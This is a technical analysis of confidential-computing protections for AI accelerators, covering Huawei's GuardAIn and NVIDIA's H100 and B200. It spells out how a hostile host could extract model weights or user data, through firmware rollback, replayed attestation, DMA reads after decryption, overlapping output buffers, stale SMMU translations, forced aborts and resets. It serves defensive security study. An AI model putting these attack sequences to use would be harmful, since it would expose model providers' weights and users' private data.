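Step 2 stops rollback, in which an attacker installs an old version that the vendor signed but that has a known flaw. Step 3 closes the gap between checking the firmware and using it. Hasan's version rule requires the new number to be higher than the last accepted one. Taken literally, this would reject the same firmware at the next start, so a practical implementation would have to accept an equal number too.

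Hasan tested the scheme only in software that imitates the monitor. Verification took 1.34 milliseconds on average, which suggests that the check is fast, and altered images failed it. The design also assumes that a real Mali GPU would let the monitor lock the firmware region, which this test does not establish.

In GuardAIn, by Dhar and colleagues, the control CPU blocks forged firmware at start-up because it lacks a valid signature. Old firmware has a valid signature, so it can start, and the model and data providers must notice the version number during the key exchange and refuse to continue. This works only if they know which versions are safe and check. A version counter on the chip would also protect providers who don't check, but it would prevent a return to older firmware after a faulty update.

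NVIDIA gives users more help with this check. The H100's attestation report has 64 records, each containing a hash of a measured component such as firmware or a configuration. Verification software inside the confidential VM downloads the approved values from NVIDIA, compares them with the report, and uses an online NVIDIA service to check that every certificate in the chain is still valid. It also replaces the root certificate with its own local copy, in case a compromised driver has supplied a false one.

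The H100 receives part of its firmware from the driver through unprotected host memory. This is safe as long as the GPU checks the bytes it will run. Its first security processor copies the initial image before verifying the signature, so the host cannot change the verified copy by altering the original afterwards.

### Imitation accelerators and borrowed reports

A hostile host could also run a program that imitates the accelerator in place of the real one. If the model provider completed a key exchange with that program, the provider would encrypt its weights with a key the attacker holds. GuardAIn prevents this with a root key, without which the program cannot authenticate its half of the exchange.

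The host might replay a report that a real device produced earlier. *T-Edge* (2024), which presents a design for FPGAs in edge devices, argues that a fresh challenge prevents this. The user rejects an old report because it contains an old challenge, and a report with the new challenge needs a new signature, which requires the device's private key. The exchange also includes the device's temporary Diffie-Hellman key, so the user shares the resulting secret with the device that signed the report and not with anyone who relayed it.

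Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) showed in *TEE.fail* how an attacker can exploit the absence of that link. They extracted a key that Intel uses for attestation by recording a server's memory traffic, which requires physical access, and could then forge the CPU's attestation. In a service that combined Intel's and NVIDIA's attestation, they presented a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer as their own. The checks passed even though the workloads ran with no protection. Relaying a report this way should gain an attacker nothing against GuardAIn, because the weights arrive encrypted under a key that only the reporting NPU shares with the model provider.

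Most accelerators in the research literature have no attestation. Wang and colleagues examined 44 devices and found 34 without it, including 18 from NVIDIA, which are all of that company's devices in the survey except the H100. Researchers added basic attestation to another seven, six of them on Xilinx FPGAs, whose circuits they could program. Of the three devices with complete attestation from their vendors, Huawei's is included because of GuardAIn itself, a research prototype with unpublished source code.

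These figures describe the hardware researchers have built on, not market shares. The list includes gaming cards more than a decade old and several chips that the studies only simulated. The consequences still apply to any device with the same gap. If a device lacks a hardware root key that its vendor vouches for, an attacker can substitute an emulated component. If it lacks recorded measurements and approved values to compare them with, an attacker can bypass secure start-up and insert code.

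Designers can work around this by putting a separate security chip with its own root key on the board or the bus, as HETEE does, or by relying on the CPU's attestation. They can also have the accelerator run a checking program, as a design called SAGE does, but Wang and colleagues note that this works only while the system is running and cannot establish trust from start-up. AMD plans to include Caliptra, an open-source root of trust, in future GPUs.

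### Debug and profiling commands

Debugging tools let developers inspect accelerator memory, so they can expose plaintext even if the firmware is genuine and the keys are safe. GuardAIn's control CPU intercepts every command message from the host's runtime and blocks those that inspect memory or profile operators.

NVIDIA blocks most direct access to the GPU's control registers when confidential mode is on. The IBM and Ohio State researchers tested this by reading the H100's entire 16 MB register space, four bytes at a time. With confidential mode off, about 8% of the positions returned data. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, 0.19% returned error codes, and 1,042 positions still returned data. NVIDIA does not publish what those registers do, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them matter.

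Restrictions like these also affect honest users. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that NVIDIA's newer B200 turns off kernel profiling and restricts its fine-grained timers in confidential mode to prevent timing leaks. The software's usual timing function sometimes returned negative durations, and the researchers had to enable a GPU debug mode to time individual submissions. A data owner therefore has reason to check the accelerator's configuration as well as its firmware version.

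### What the encryption costs

GuardAIn's encryption operator processes data in 1 KB pieces and reaches 6.1 GB per second across the four AI CPUs. It uses this size because with larger pieces the cores compete for cache and throughput falls to about 1.6 GB per second. On the B200, Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB per second for large transfers, limited by a single CPU core for each GPU.

The largest relative slowdown comes when the model loads, because the NPU has to decrypt all the model's weights. On GPT-Neo-125M, a small language model with 125 million parameters, GuardAIn increased load time by 50% to 71%. The increase was about 0.17 seconds in every case, including the time to lock memory and check the tasks. The percentage was highest for 2,000-token inputs because the ordinary load time was shortest there, as shorter inputs need an extra padding layer.

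The 0.17 seconds fits the slower encryption rate better than the peak. At 16-bit precision, the model takes up 0.25 GB, and decrypting it would take about 0.16 seconds at 1.6 GB per second but only 0.04 at 6.1. If the slower rate applies, an 8-billion-parameter model would take around 10 seconds to decrypt. Dhar and colleagues report that Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters takes 26 seconds to load, and cloud services usually keep models loaded to avoid such delays, so users would rarely notice.

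During inference, the model is already in plaintext on the NPU, which has to decrypt only the new input and encrypt the result. On GPT-Neo-125M, the added time made up a much smaller share of the ordinary inference time as inputs grew:

| Input length in tokens | Added time as a share of ordinary inference time |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | 16.03% |
| 100 | 13.74% |
| 500 | 5.34% |
| 1,000 | 2.60% |
| 1,500 | 1.55% |
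| 2,000 | 0.91% |

On the Llama models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, the share stayed below 0.1% at every length tested.

Encryption adds a smaller share of time to longer inputs mainly because computation grows faster than encryption. Encrypting twice as many tokens takes about twice as long, while Dhar and colleagues describe the computation as growing with the square of the input length. If encryption takes e × n and computation c × n² for n tokens, the added share is e / (c × n), which halves whenever the input doubles. The measurements follow this only roughly. The share barely fell between 50 and 100 tokens, but fell by almost two thirds between 1,000 and 2,000.

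Model size has a similar effect, because a bigger model does far more arithmetic on each token while the encrypted prompt stays the same size. The NPU can also decrypt the next batch of data on its AI CPUs while the AI Cores are still working on the current one, which hides most of the delay after the first batch. Encryption takes on the order of 100 microseconds, compared with a few milliseconds for the computation.

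These measurements used one request at a time on a single NPU. Dhar and colleagues report that larger batches raise the overhead slightly. A chatbot could also face a delay that they do not report, because it generates text one token at a time. If the user's browser must decrypt the scores and choose each token, every token needs a network round trip.

Asad and Grunseid put the overhead of confidential mode on the B200 at about 1–3% for well-configured inference and 30–40% for common software as shipped. Much of the difference comes from encrypting commands. In confidential mode, each submission to the GPU took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. In a synthetic test with about 181 submissions per token step, confidential mode made eager execution 2.41 times slower, but capturing the whole step as one graph reduced that to 1.04 times. GuardAIn avoids this overhead partly by encrypting less.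 Its host builds the task list in plaintext, and the NPU checks it.

GuardAIn also leaves the accelerator's own memory unencrypted. Wang and colleagues simulated nine language models on a system where the CPU and the NPU each encrypt memory, but in blocks of different sizes. Reconciling the block sizes added 48–73% to the time before the first token and 40–45% to generation time.

### Plaintext on the accelerator

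The AI Cores can only compute on plaintext weights and inputs. Dhar and colleagues rule out methods for computing on encrypted data, such as homomorphic encryption, because they are too slow for this use. In GuardAIn, the decrypted weights therefore stay in the NPU's memory from the first inference until the model is unloaded, and each input and result is there in plaintext during its own pass.

An ordinary Ascend 910A leaves that memory open to DMA, so the host could wait for the NPU to decrypt the weights and then copy them without needing K_M. It could also change the weights after they pass the MAC check, or read a result before the NPU encrypts it. The NPU therefore has to block the host's access before it decrypts anything, and restore that access only after it has encrypted the result and erased the input.

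## Malicious DMA and remapped device memory

A hostile host can exploit its ordinary access to accelerator memory by reading memory after the NPU has decrypted it, writing to memory after the NPU has verified it, or declaring an output region that overlaps the model. Removing the host's mapping blocks the reads and writes. Even when done perfectly, it doesn't stop the overlap attack, because the NPU gives the host access to the output region at the end of the run. Preventing that attack requires a separate rule about where the host may place buffers.

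### The three attacks on the matrix example

Suppose the matrix multiplication reads the weights of one layer, M1, from address 0xf1 and a user's data, M2, from 0xf3. The operator's code is at 0x20, its workspace is at 0xa0, and it writes the result, M3, to 0xf5.

A DMA read of 0xf1 returns ciphertext before the NPU decrypts anything. GuardAIn decrypts in place, so the same read after decryption returns the weights. Reads of 0xf3 and 0x20 return the user's data and the operator's code.

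The result and the workspace need protection too, because they can reveal the weights indirectly. A host that signs up as its own customer can choose M2. If it chooses the identity matrix, M3 equals M1. For any other invertible M2, the host can compute M1 = M3 × M2⁻¹. In a deep model, the host could not choose the input to a middle layer, but if it could read that layer's input and output for enough prompts, it could recover the weights with the same algebra.

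If the host changes ciphertext, the MAC check fails and the run stops, but nothing detects a change made to the memory after the check. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Overwriting M1 with zeros would make M3 all zeros, which a user would probably notice, but a few altered weights could bias the answers without obvious signs. Because the NPU verifies the model once and then keeps it decrypted in memory, one write could corrupt every answer until someone reloads the model.

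In the overlap attack, the host declares that the output spans 0xf1 to 0xf6, although M3 occupies only 0xf5 and 0xf6. The operator computes M3 as usual. The NPU then encrypts the whole declared region under the data provider's key, K_D, and gives the host access to it. A data provider who decrypts the region finds M1 and M2 before M3.

### How GuardAIn locks memory

GuardAIn's lock depends on the SMMU at the NPU's end of the PCIe connection. Dhar and colleagues give control of it to a memory manager on the NPU's control CPU. The lock works as follows:

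1. The host calls executeModel to launch the run. The task scheduler intercepts the call and sends a message to the memory manager through memory that the host cannot reach.
2. The memory manager calls dma_unmap_page, a Linux kernel function, to remove the SMMU's entries for the model, the data and the workspace. If this fails, the NPU aborts the run.
3. The memory manager confirms that it has finished. Only then does the task scheduler start verification and decryption.
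4. After the run, the AI CPUs encrypt the result and overwrite the input with zeros. The memory manager then restores the host's mappings to those two regions.

The AI Cores can still reach the model during the run, because they translate addresses through a separate SMMU. The weights, the operator code and the workspace stay locked until the host unloads the model or resets the NPU. The input and output regions are locked and unlocked anew for each request.

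To prevent the host from regaining its mapping during a run, Dhar and colleagues let only the task scheduler call the functions that add, remove or restore SMMU entries. The host can communicate with the task scheduler only by submitting tasks, and executeModel is the only task that triggers an unmapping. The scheduler restores the mapping only when a run ends. A host could still try to interrupt the NPU between these steps, which is a separate attack.

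A host could also tell another device, such as a network card, to read the NPU's memory. That request would have to arrive over PCIe as well, so the lock should stop it.

Dhar and colleagues give two accounts of what the lock covers. In one, the memory manager removes the mappings for the model, data and workspace. In the other, it removes every mapping, including the one to the task queue. The broader lock is safer because a host that could still write to the queue could alter tasks after the NPU had checked them.

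### The overlap rule

To prevent overlaps, the memory manager records every region the host has allocated and whether its DMA transfers go to the device (weights, code and inputs), from the device (results), or both. When the host declares an output region, the memory manager checks it against the record and rejects it if it overlaps an existing region. In the example, it would reject an output region from 0xf1 to 0xf6 because M1 and M2 lie inside it.

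The rule also has to account for page size, because an SMMU permits or blocks access to whole pages, which are 4 KB in the GuardAIn prototype. All the addresses in the matrix example would fit on one page. If M3 shared a page with the end of M1, unlocking M3 would also unlock that part of M1, even though the two regions do not overlap. The host could then read those weights in plaintext without K_D. The memory manager therefore has to give the output its own pages or compare whole pages when it checks for overlaps. Dhar and colleagues do not say whether it does either.

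Duplicate mappings are another possible gap. The host's runtime manages the NPU's page table, so it could try to map two virtual addresses to one physical location. M3 might then have an unused virtual address that maps to the memory holding M1. A check on physical addresses would catch this, but a check on virtual addresses would not. Dhar and colleagues say that the memory manager tracks addresses, but they don't specify which kind.

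In an August advisory, Intel (2025) disclosed a high-severity flaw in how some Xeon 6 processors handled overlap between protected memory ranges. The flaw affected TDX, Intel's technology for confidential VMs, and could let a privileged user gain further privileges. Intel released a microcode update to fix it.

### Stale translations and unfinished transfers

The host may still be able to access device memory after the memory manager deletes the corresponding entry from the SMMU's table. Looking up the table for every transfer would be slow, so the hardware caches recent translations in a translation lookaside buffer (TLB). The Ascend 910A's PCIe module has one. If the host reads 0xf1 just before launch, the translation may still be in the TLB after the table entry is deleted, and the next read of 0xf1 could succeed.

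Transfers that have already started are a related problem. The SMMU may have approved a read that has not yet reached memory, or a write may be waiting in a buffer. A late read could return decrypted weights, and a late write could change a weight after the MAC check. A complete lock therefore has to:

1. remove the entries from the table;
2. tell the SMMU to discard its cached translations;
3. wait for the SMMU to confirm that it has done so;
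4. wait for every transfer that it has already approved to finish;
5. report to the task scheduler that the memory is locked.

Operating systems sometimes delay the second and third steps because discarding cached translations takes time. Linux offers a strict mode, which discards them at every unmapping, and a lazy mode, which discards them in batches. In lazy mode, a device can keep using an address for a short time after the driver has unmapped it. An administrator who trusts the devices in a server may accept that risk for speed. In GuardAIn, the device is trusted and the host is hostile, so the delay would give the attacker a chance to read plaintext.

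Dhar and colleagues do not discuss cached translations or unfinished transfers, so it is unclear whether GuardAIn closes this gap. It may do so if the small Linux kernel on the control CPU runs in strict mode, where the unmapping function discards the cached translations before it returns. Dhar and colleagues do not report which mode the kernel uses.

Their timings are only weak evidence. Mapping and unmapping 1,124 KB took almost exactly the same time, about 485 microseconds each, although normally only unmapping requires the SMMU to discard translations. Discarding them may be very fast on the 910A, or the unmapping function may return without waiting for that to finish.

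Fixing this should add little overhead. The memory manager could remove all the entries and then clear the entire cache once, instead of once per page. A basic test would also be easy to run. It would start a long DMA read of the model's memory just before launch and check the returned data for plaintext. Dhar and colleagues report no such test.

Decrypting in place makes these gaps more dangerous, because an address that held ciphertext soon holds plaintext. If the NPU instead decrypted into memory that the host had never been able to reach, a stale translation would lead only to ciphertext. Storing both an encrypted and a decrypted copy is impractical for large models, though, since a single copy of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 nearly fills the 910A's memory. Moving the model through a small buffer in pieces would avoid storing it twice, but the NPU would have to copy the data once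 more.

### What locking costs

In the GuardAIn prototype, mapping or unmapping a single 4 KB page takes 2.47 microseconds. The time per page falls to about 1.7 microseconds when the NPU handles a few hundred pages together.

Llama-2-7B has 7 billion parameters, which take up about 14 GB at 16-bit precision, or about 3.4 million pages. At 2.47 microseconds per page, unmapping them would take 8.4 seconds, and at 1.7 microseconds it would take 5.9. Dhar and colleagues report about 7 seconds, which falls between these estimates. Larger pages reduce the cost dramatically:

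| Page size | Time per page | Pages for 14 GB | Time for Llama-2-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 KB | 2.47 microseconds | About 3.4 million | About 7 seconds, as reported |
| 1 GB | About 15 microseconds | 14 | About 0.2 milliseconds, by calculation |

Unmapping may also explain much of the 0.17 seconds that GuardAIn added to the load time of GPT-Neo-125M. The published total does not separate unmapping time from decryption time, but decryption at the peak rate would account for only part of the delay. Unmapping the model's 4 KB pages would take another 0.11 to 0.15 seconds, roughly the rest. If unmapping is the cause, larger pages would remove most of the delay.

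Individual requests involve far fewer pages. If each token takes 4 bytes, a 2,000-token prompt takes up two pages. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so its 16-bit scores for the next token take up another 16. Unmapping and remapping all 18 pages would take about 90 microseconds, which is similar to the time for encryption and far less than the seconds that Llama models take for inference.

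One-gigabyte pages would be a poor choice for the small input and output buffers. These buffers must open after every request while the model stays locked, so they cannot share a page with it. On a 32 GB chip, two nearly empty 1 GB pages would waste about 6% of the memory. Using 1 GB pages for the model and 4 KB pages for the buffers would avoid most of that waste, if the NPU's memory manager can handle both sizes.

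### NVIDIA's protected region and staging buffers

NVIDIA's H100 uses a fixed boundary instead of locking and unlocking memory for each run. In confidential mode, the GPU reserves a large part of its memory, for example 90%, as a compute protected region, and a firewall blocks direct access to this region from the bus (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, 2025).

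Data enters and leaves through staging buffers in ordinary host memory, which both the hypervisor and the GPU can read. When the driver in the confidential VM sends data to the GPU's control processor, the transfer works like this:

1. The driver encrypts the data in the VM's private memory.
2. It copies the ciphertext to a staging buffer.
3. It sends the GPU an encrypted command with the size of the data, its location in the staging buffer, and its destination in the protected region.
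4. The control processor fetches the ciphertext by DMA, decrypts it, and writes the plaintext to the destination.

Results take the reverse route, and the GPU's copy engines apply the same principle to other transfers.

Ciphertext and plaintext have different addresses, and the host never has a mapping to the plaintext. Stale address translations could matter when the GPU first sets up the boundary, but confidential mode takes effect only after a reset. GuardAIn has to remove the host's access again for every new input, so each request depends on complete unmapping.

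Once a compute engine on the H100 has accessed the protected region, the GPU's memory management unit also stops it from reaching any memory outside. If a hostile host pointed an operator's output at a staging buffer, the write would cause a fault and no weights would leak. The host also has less opportunity to create overlaps inside the region, because the driver that allocates memory runs in the confidential VM. This protection depends on the VM staying secure, and Dhar and colleagues do not credit NVIDIA's design with protecting a model provider and a data provider from each other.

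The fixed boundary uses up memory, since reserving 90% of a 32 GB chip would leave 3.2 GB outside the region. Each transfer also needs an extra copy through the staging buffer, and the host can learn something from the plaintext there. Gu and colleagues found that the driver keeps a table of 129 physical addresses in unprotected memory so that the GPU can find the pages of its command and status queues. The first entry is the table's own address, so a host can find the table, and through it every message in the queues, by searching memory for a page that begins with its own address. Each command's plaintext header includes a count of its parts, from which the host can infer the type of a longer command with high accuracy. Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting this metadata too.

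### The register scan

The firewall also has to protect the GPU's control registers, because a host that could change the GPU's page tables or restart its engines might get around the protected region. A PCIe device exposes its registers and memory through address windows called base address registers (BARs). On the H100, BAR0 covers 16 MB and gives access to the control registers. The host's driver can use this window even after the host has assigned the GPU to a confidential VM.

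The register scan by Gu and colleagues covered this whole window, with one H100 in ordinary mode and another in confidential mode:

| Result of the read | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| Error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |
| Other value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |

The 1,042 fields total about 4 KB. Gu and colleagues call on NVIDIA to explain what the fields do and why managing the GPU requires them.

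The firewall returns zero for a protected register, so neither an attacker nor an outside researcher can distinguish that register from an address with nothing behind it. The scan also tested only reads. A register that returns zero might still accept a write, and an attacker would need to write to registers to change the GPU's behaviour. The results show that the firewall hides almost everything from reads, but a similar test of writes would be needed to show that the host cannot change anything. Dhar and colleagues report neither kind of scan for the 910A, where GuardAIn depends on the control CPU to intercept the host's commands.

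### Region checks for shared memory

An integrated accelerator shares the CPU's memory, so something more privileged than the operating system has to protect M1, M2 and M3 there. On phones and embedded chips, firmware usually does this by setting up access rules in hardware, which then checks each memory access against them.

Wang and colleagues found this approach in 11 of the 17 designs for integrated accelerators in their survey, but in only one of 34 for discrete accelerators. Most discrete designs, 26 of the 34, control access on the accelerator itself. The survey compares three hardware mechanisms with ordinary address translation:

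| | Arm TZASC | Arm GPC | RISC-V PMP | Address translation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest region | 32 KB | 4 KB | 4 bytes | 4 KB |
| Number of regions | Limited | Unlimited | Limited | Unlimited |
| Separate read and write permission | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Control over running code | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Example designs | StrongBox, GR-T | ACAI, CAGE, Portal | sNPU, sIOPMP | StrongBox, AvaGPU, Cronus, ACAI |

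The TrustZone Address Space Controller (TZASC) belongs to Arm's older TrustZone technology, and granule protection checks (GPC) are part of Arm's newer confidential computing architecture. PMP stands for physical memory protection.

For the matrix example, the ideal rules would let the accelerator execute the operator's code without changing it, read M1 and M2, and write M3. TZASC can make the weights read-only, but it supports a limited number of regions, which a model with many scattered buffers could soon use up. It also rounds each region up to a multiple of 32 KB. GPC handles any number of 4 KB pages, but it cannot separate reading from writing, so an operator allowed to read the weights could also overwrite them. PMP offers the finest control, but it also supports only a limited number of regions.

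Wang and colleagues conclude that firmware-controlled checks are insufficient alone because commercial accelerators need finer permissions than the checks provide. Many designs therefore combine them with address translation, which can set separate permissions for each page. This only works if trusted software manages the page tables, since a hostile operating system could otherwise map the weights to any address. Translation also brings back stale cached entries when the trusted software withdraws a permission.

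### Encrypting the PCIe link

Locking memory does not protect data as it travels between a CPU and a discrete accelerator. GuardAIn and the H100 encrypt data before it reaches the bus. The PCIe standard now offers an alternative, Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), in which the hardware at each end of a connection encrypts every packet. IDE uses AES-GCM to hide the contents and detect changed or replayed packets.

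IDE can protect a single link or a whole path. With link encryption, each switch decrypts the packets and encrypts them again. Synopsys' *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL* explains that selectively encrypted packets pass through switches unchanged, so a compromised switch can copy only ciphertext.

IDE alone does not stop a hostile host from issuing DMA, because encryption starts at the CPU's PCIe port and a malicious request sent through that port would be encrypted like any other. A companion protocol, TDISP, controls which virtual machine may use a device. Together, the two protocols can allow direct access without staging buffers and their extra copies, and Gu and colleagues say NVIDIA planned to support this in its Blackwell GPUs. Dhar and colleagues rejected this approach because it needs new hardware on both sides of the PCIe link and requires trust in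 parts of the host, such as its motherboard and chipset.

In December 2025, PCI-SIG, the industry group that maintains the PCIe standard, disclosed three flaws in the IDE specification. Four Intel employees had found them. CERT/CC's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025), a notice from a US center that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, describes all three:

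| Flaw | What goes wrong | Possible result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forbidden IDE Reordering | The receiver lacks a check on the order of packets | It processes stale data |
| Completion Timeout Redirection | The receiver does not fully clear a read request that has timed out | It accepts an attacker's packet as the reply if the tag matches |
| Delayed Posted Redirection | The system does not fully flush an encrypted stream or change its key | The receiver accepts old packets |

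Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* explains that the reordering flaw can let a read overtake an earlier write. If a read of 0xf5 overtook the write that puts M3 there, it would return the address's previous contents. In the timeout flaw, the tag is a number that matches each reply to its request, not the authentication tag that AES-GCM uses to detect changes. AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* attributes the reordering flaw to insufficient guidance on packet order and on keeping tags unique.

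The other two flaws, like the possible gap in GuardAIn's lock, come from old requests or data that remain active after a change. The experts who wrote and reviewed the IDE specification missed these flaws, which is a good reason to test whether GuardAIn's unmapping is complete.

The PCI-SIG notice quoted by The Hacker News (2025) warns that an attacker could "breach isolation between trusted execution environments" on systems that use IDE and TDISP. It also says the consequences depend on the implementation and could include information disclosure, privilege escalation, or denial of service.

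All three flaws nevertheless received low severity scores, 3.0 out of 10 under one version of the standard scoring system and 1.8 under a newer one. The scores are low partly because the attacker needs privileged access to the machine. That is little reassurance in confidential computing, where the threat model already gives the hostile host this access. In its December advisory, Intel (2025) describes the attacker as privileged system software, which closely matches a hostile host. Intel also rates the attacks as highly complex and their effects on confidentiality and integrity as low, and these reasons for a low score still apply.

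CERT/CC lists Intel and AMD as affected and NVIDIA as unaffected, but does not explain NVIDIA's status. The affected products include Intel's Xeon 6 processors with performance cores and AMD's EPYC 9005 series. These flaws would not expose data in GuardAIn, which does not use IDE and has data owners encrypt their data before the host receives it.

PCI-SIG drafted a specification change to prevent the reordering and planned to include it in PCIe versions 6.5 and 7.1. Manufacturers can also apply it to existing PCIe 5 systems. Because IDE works below the operating system, software may not detect an attack. CERT/CC advises users to install firmware updates from their hardware suppliers.

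## Interrupting the accelerator between phases

Locking protects plaintext only if the lock is complete before decryption begins and stays in place until the NPU has encrypted the result. In GuardAIn, the control CPU locks the memory and the AI CPUs decrypt the data. A hostile host can interrupt the NPU by sending a signal that makes a processor pause to handle something else. If the control CPU paused while the AI CPUs went ahead with decryption, the weights could appear in memory that the host can still read.

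### The eight phases

A protected run has eight phases:

1. Load: the host copies the encrypted model and the encrypted input to the NPU's memory.
2. Lock: the host calls executeModel, and the memory manager on the control CPU removes the host's mappings to the model, the input and the workspace.
3. Verify: the task scheduler and an AI CPU operator check the tasks and the operator code.
4. Decrypt: the AI CPUs decrypt the weights and the input in place.
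5. Execute: the NPU runs the model and writes the result to a region that the host cannot reach.
6. Encrypt: the AI CPUs encrypt the result under the data provider's key.
7. Clear: the AI CPUs overwrite the input with zeros.
8. Unlock: the memory manager restores the host's mappings to the input and result regions.

Verification and decryption overlap a little, because the AI CPUs must decrypt the operator binaries to check them. The paper gives the last phases in two orders. In one listing, the host copies the result out before the NPU clears the input. In the memory lifecycle diagram, the NPU clears the input first and then unlocks both regions together. Either order is safe if the result region holds only ciphertext and the input region only zeros when each is unlocked.

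In the lifecycle that Dhar and colleagues describe, only the first run goes through every phase, and the model stays locked afterward. Each later request repeats a shorter loop: load the input, lock the input and output regions, decrypt, execute, encrypt, clear, unlock. The model is therefore protected only if one lock holds for days or weeks, and protecting users' data requires the NPU to perform these steps in the right order on every request.

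### What a host could gain in each gap

The host wants a phase to start although an earlier one has not finished. The table shows what it could gain between each pair of phases:

| Gap | What the host could gain by interrupting | What stops it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Load and lock | Time to alter the encrypted model, the input or the tasks | Nothing prevents the change, but later checks detect it |
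| Lock and verify | An unfinished lock, so that it can swap tasks or code after the check | The scheduler starts verifying only after the memory manager confirms the lock |
| Verify and decrypt | Plaintext weights in memory it can still reach | The same confirmation |
| Decrypt and execute | Time to read or alter plaintext | The lock, however long the pause lasts |
| Execute and encrypt | A result that the NPU never encrypts | The scheduler unlocks only after the completion queue shows that encryption succeeded |
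| Encrypt and clear | The user's input, if its region opens before the NPU erases it | The scheduler waits for every AI CPU operation, including the erasure |
| Clear and unlock | Only delay | The input region holds zeros and the result region holds ciphertext |
| Unlock and next load | The decrypted model, if the session ends without erasing it | The scheduler has the model erased before the memory manager restores the mapping |

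Dhar and colleagues analyse in detail an interruption between locking and decryption and another between result encryption and unlocking. The effects of interruptions at other points follow from the rest of their design.

### Between locking and decryption

If executeModel started unmapping and decryption at the same moment, roughly two thirds of Llama-2-7B's weights would be in plaintext and still accessible to the host when decryption finished, even without an attack. Unmapping the model in 4 KB pages takes about 7 seconds, but the AI CPUs could decrypt its 14 GB in about 2.3 seconds at their peak rate. A host that kept the control CPU busy could widen the gap between decryption and unmapping.

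GuardAIn's scheduler avoids this race by waiting for the memory manager to confirm the lock before starting the checks and then the operator that decrypts.

An interrupt during the unmapping keeps the memory manager from sending its confirmation, so the scheduler starts nothing, and any memory the host can still reach holds ciphertext. An interrupt after the confirmation does not help the host, because it has already lost its access.

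The confirmation is only as reliable as the unmapping it depends on. If the SMMU still held a cached translation, the host could read the weights even if every phase ran in the right order.

### Between encryption and unlocking

At the end of the run, the host's goal is to make the NPU unlock the result region while it still holds plaintext. The useful moment to interrupt is after the model has written its result and before the AI CPUs have finished encrypting it. Dhar and colleagues describe a slightly later interruption, after the result is encrypted but before the region is unlocked.

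The scheduler signals the memory manager to unlock the result only after the scheduler's completion queue shows that all the AI CPU operations have succeeded. If the host disrupts the encryption, the queue records a failure or nothing, so the result stays locked and the user gets no answer.

The paper describes this signal less consistently than the first one. In the security analysis, the scheduler reads the completion queue and then requests the unlocking. In the implementation section, the encryption operator notifies the control CPU, which then allows the remapping. These accounts are consistent if the operator's message goes through the scheduler, which is supposed to be the only component that can restore a mapping. If the message goes straight to the control CPU, the completion queue does not guard the unlocking, and the protection depends on the operator never sending its message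 early. That may be good enough, since the operator is part of the signed firmware, but it is not the argument the security analysis makes.

### What "atomic" means here

Dhar and colleagues call this ordering an atomic property. The design guarantees that decryption never comes before the lock and that unlocking never comes before encryption. This differs from the usual meaning of atomic in computing, where an operation happens completely or not at all and nobody can observe or disturb it halfway, because the host can stop a GuardAIn run partway through.

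A host that interrupts a run can therefore make it stall, because a confirmation never arrives, or abort, because a step reports failure. Both are denial of service, which GuardAIn is not designed to prevent.

Dhar and colleagues describe no limit on how long the scheduler can wait, so a host might be able to stall the NPU for hours while the weights and a user's prompt are in plaintext. The host could not read them directly, but it would have more time for other attacks. A timer could erase the NPU's memory after a set delay. The host could then force a reload by stalling past that delay, but a host that can switch the machine off can already force one.

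### Testing the argument

Some of the argument's premises are better supported than others. The analysis is informal, and outsiders can check its reasoning but not the firmware, because Huawei has not released the source code.

| Premise | What Dhar and colleagues report | Support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The host cannot forge the lock confirmation | The message passes through shared memory that the host cannot access | Stated in the design |
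| The host cannot write to the completion queue | The host's runtime reads the queue; they report nothing about writing | None |
| A failed unmapping stops the run | The device aborts | Stated, without saying how it detects the failure |
| An abort leaves no plaintext readable | A general rule allows unlocking only after the NPU has re-encrypted or erased the memory | Stated as a rule, described only for runs that finish |
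| A reset leaves no plaintext readable | The model stays locked until a reset; they report nothing about what the memory holds afterwards | None |

The completion queue matters most for protecting users' results. If the host's runtime could write to the queue, the host could interrupt the encryption, add a false success entry, and wait for the scheduler to unlock a plaintext result. A read-only mapping would prevent this, as would a private copy of the queue that only the scheduler can use. The paper gives two accounts of the lock, and in one of them every mapping is removed during a run. That would also work, but the host could not follow progress until the run ended.

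The loop may run thousands of times, and each pass leaves an entry recording successful encryption. To avoid relying on an old entry, the scheduler has to match each one to the current pass, for example by numbering the passes. It has to check lock confirmations the same way, especially because the AI CPUs can decrypt the next batch while the AI Cores are still working on the current one. Some buffers are then open to the host while others hold plaintext, so accepting a confirmation for the wrong buffer could expose plaintext to the host.

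Unmapping failures may be hard to notice because the ordinary Linux function dma_unmap_page returns no value to show whether it worked. Huawei may have modified the function, or the memory manager may read the SMMU's table afterwards to check. Reading the table would be more convincing because it tests the result directly.

Aborts deserve more attention than they get in the paper, because the host can cause one on purpose. The host delivers the tags that the AI CPUs use to check the operators, so it could supply a wrong tag for the final check, which happens after the AI CPUs have decrypted the operator binaries. The run would then abort with the model provider's code in plaintext. If the abort routine restored the host's mappings, as happens at the end of a normal run, the host could copy the code. Under the general rule, the firmware would have to erase the binaries first or leave them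 locked.

A reset is harder to handle because the firmware that enforces the rule also restarts. Memory chips keep their contents while they are powered and regularly refreshed, and often for a short time afterwards. A host could run the model, wait for the NPU to decrypt the weights, reset the NPU, then remap the memory and read it. New session keys would not prevent this, because the weights are already in plaintext.

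The firmware can prevent this by overwriting all of the NPU's memory at start-up, before it allows any DMA from the host. Erasing 32 GB would take only about 30 milliseconds at around a terabyte per second, a typical bandwidth for this kind of memory. Huawei's firmware may already do this. Filling the memory with a known pattern, resetting the NPU, and reading the memory back would show whether it does.

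### Erasing memory on NVIDIA's confidential GPUs

A hostile host can move a GPU between confidential VMs, so leftover data was an obvious concern for NVIDIA's designers. Gu and colleagues traced how the H100 erases, or "scrubs", its memory.

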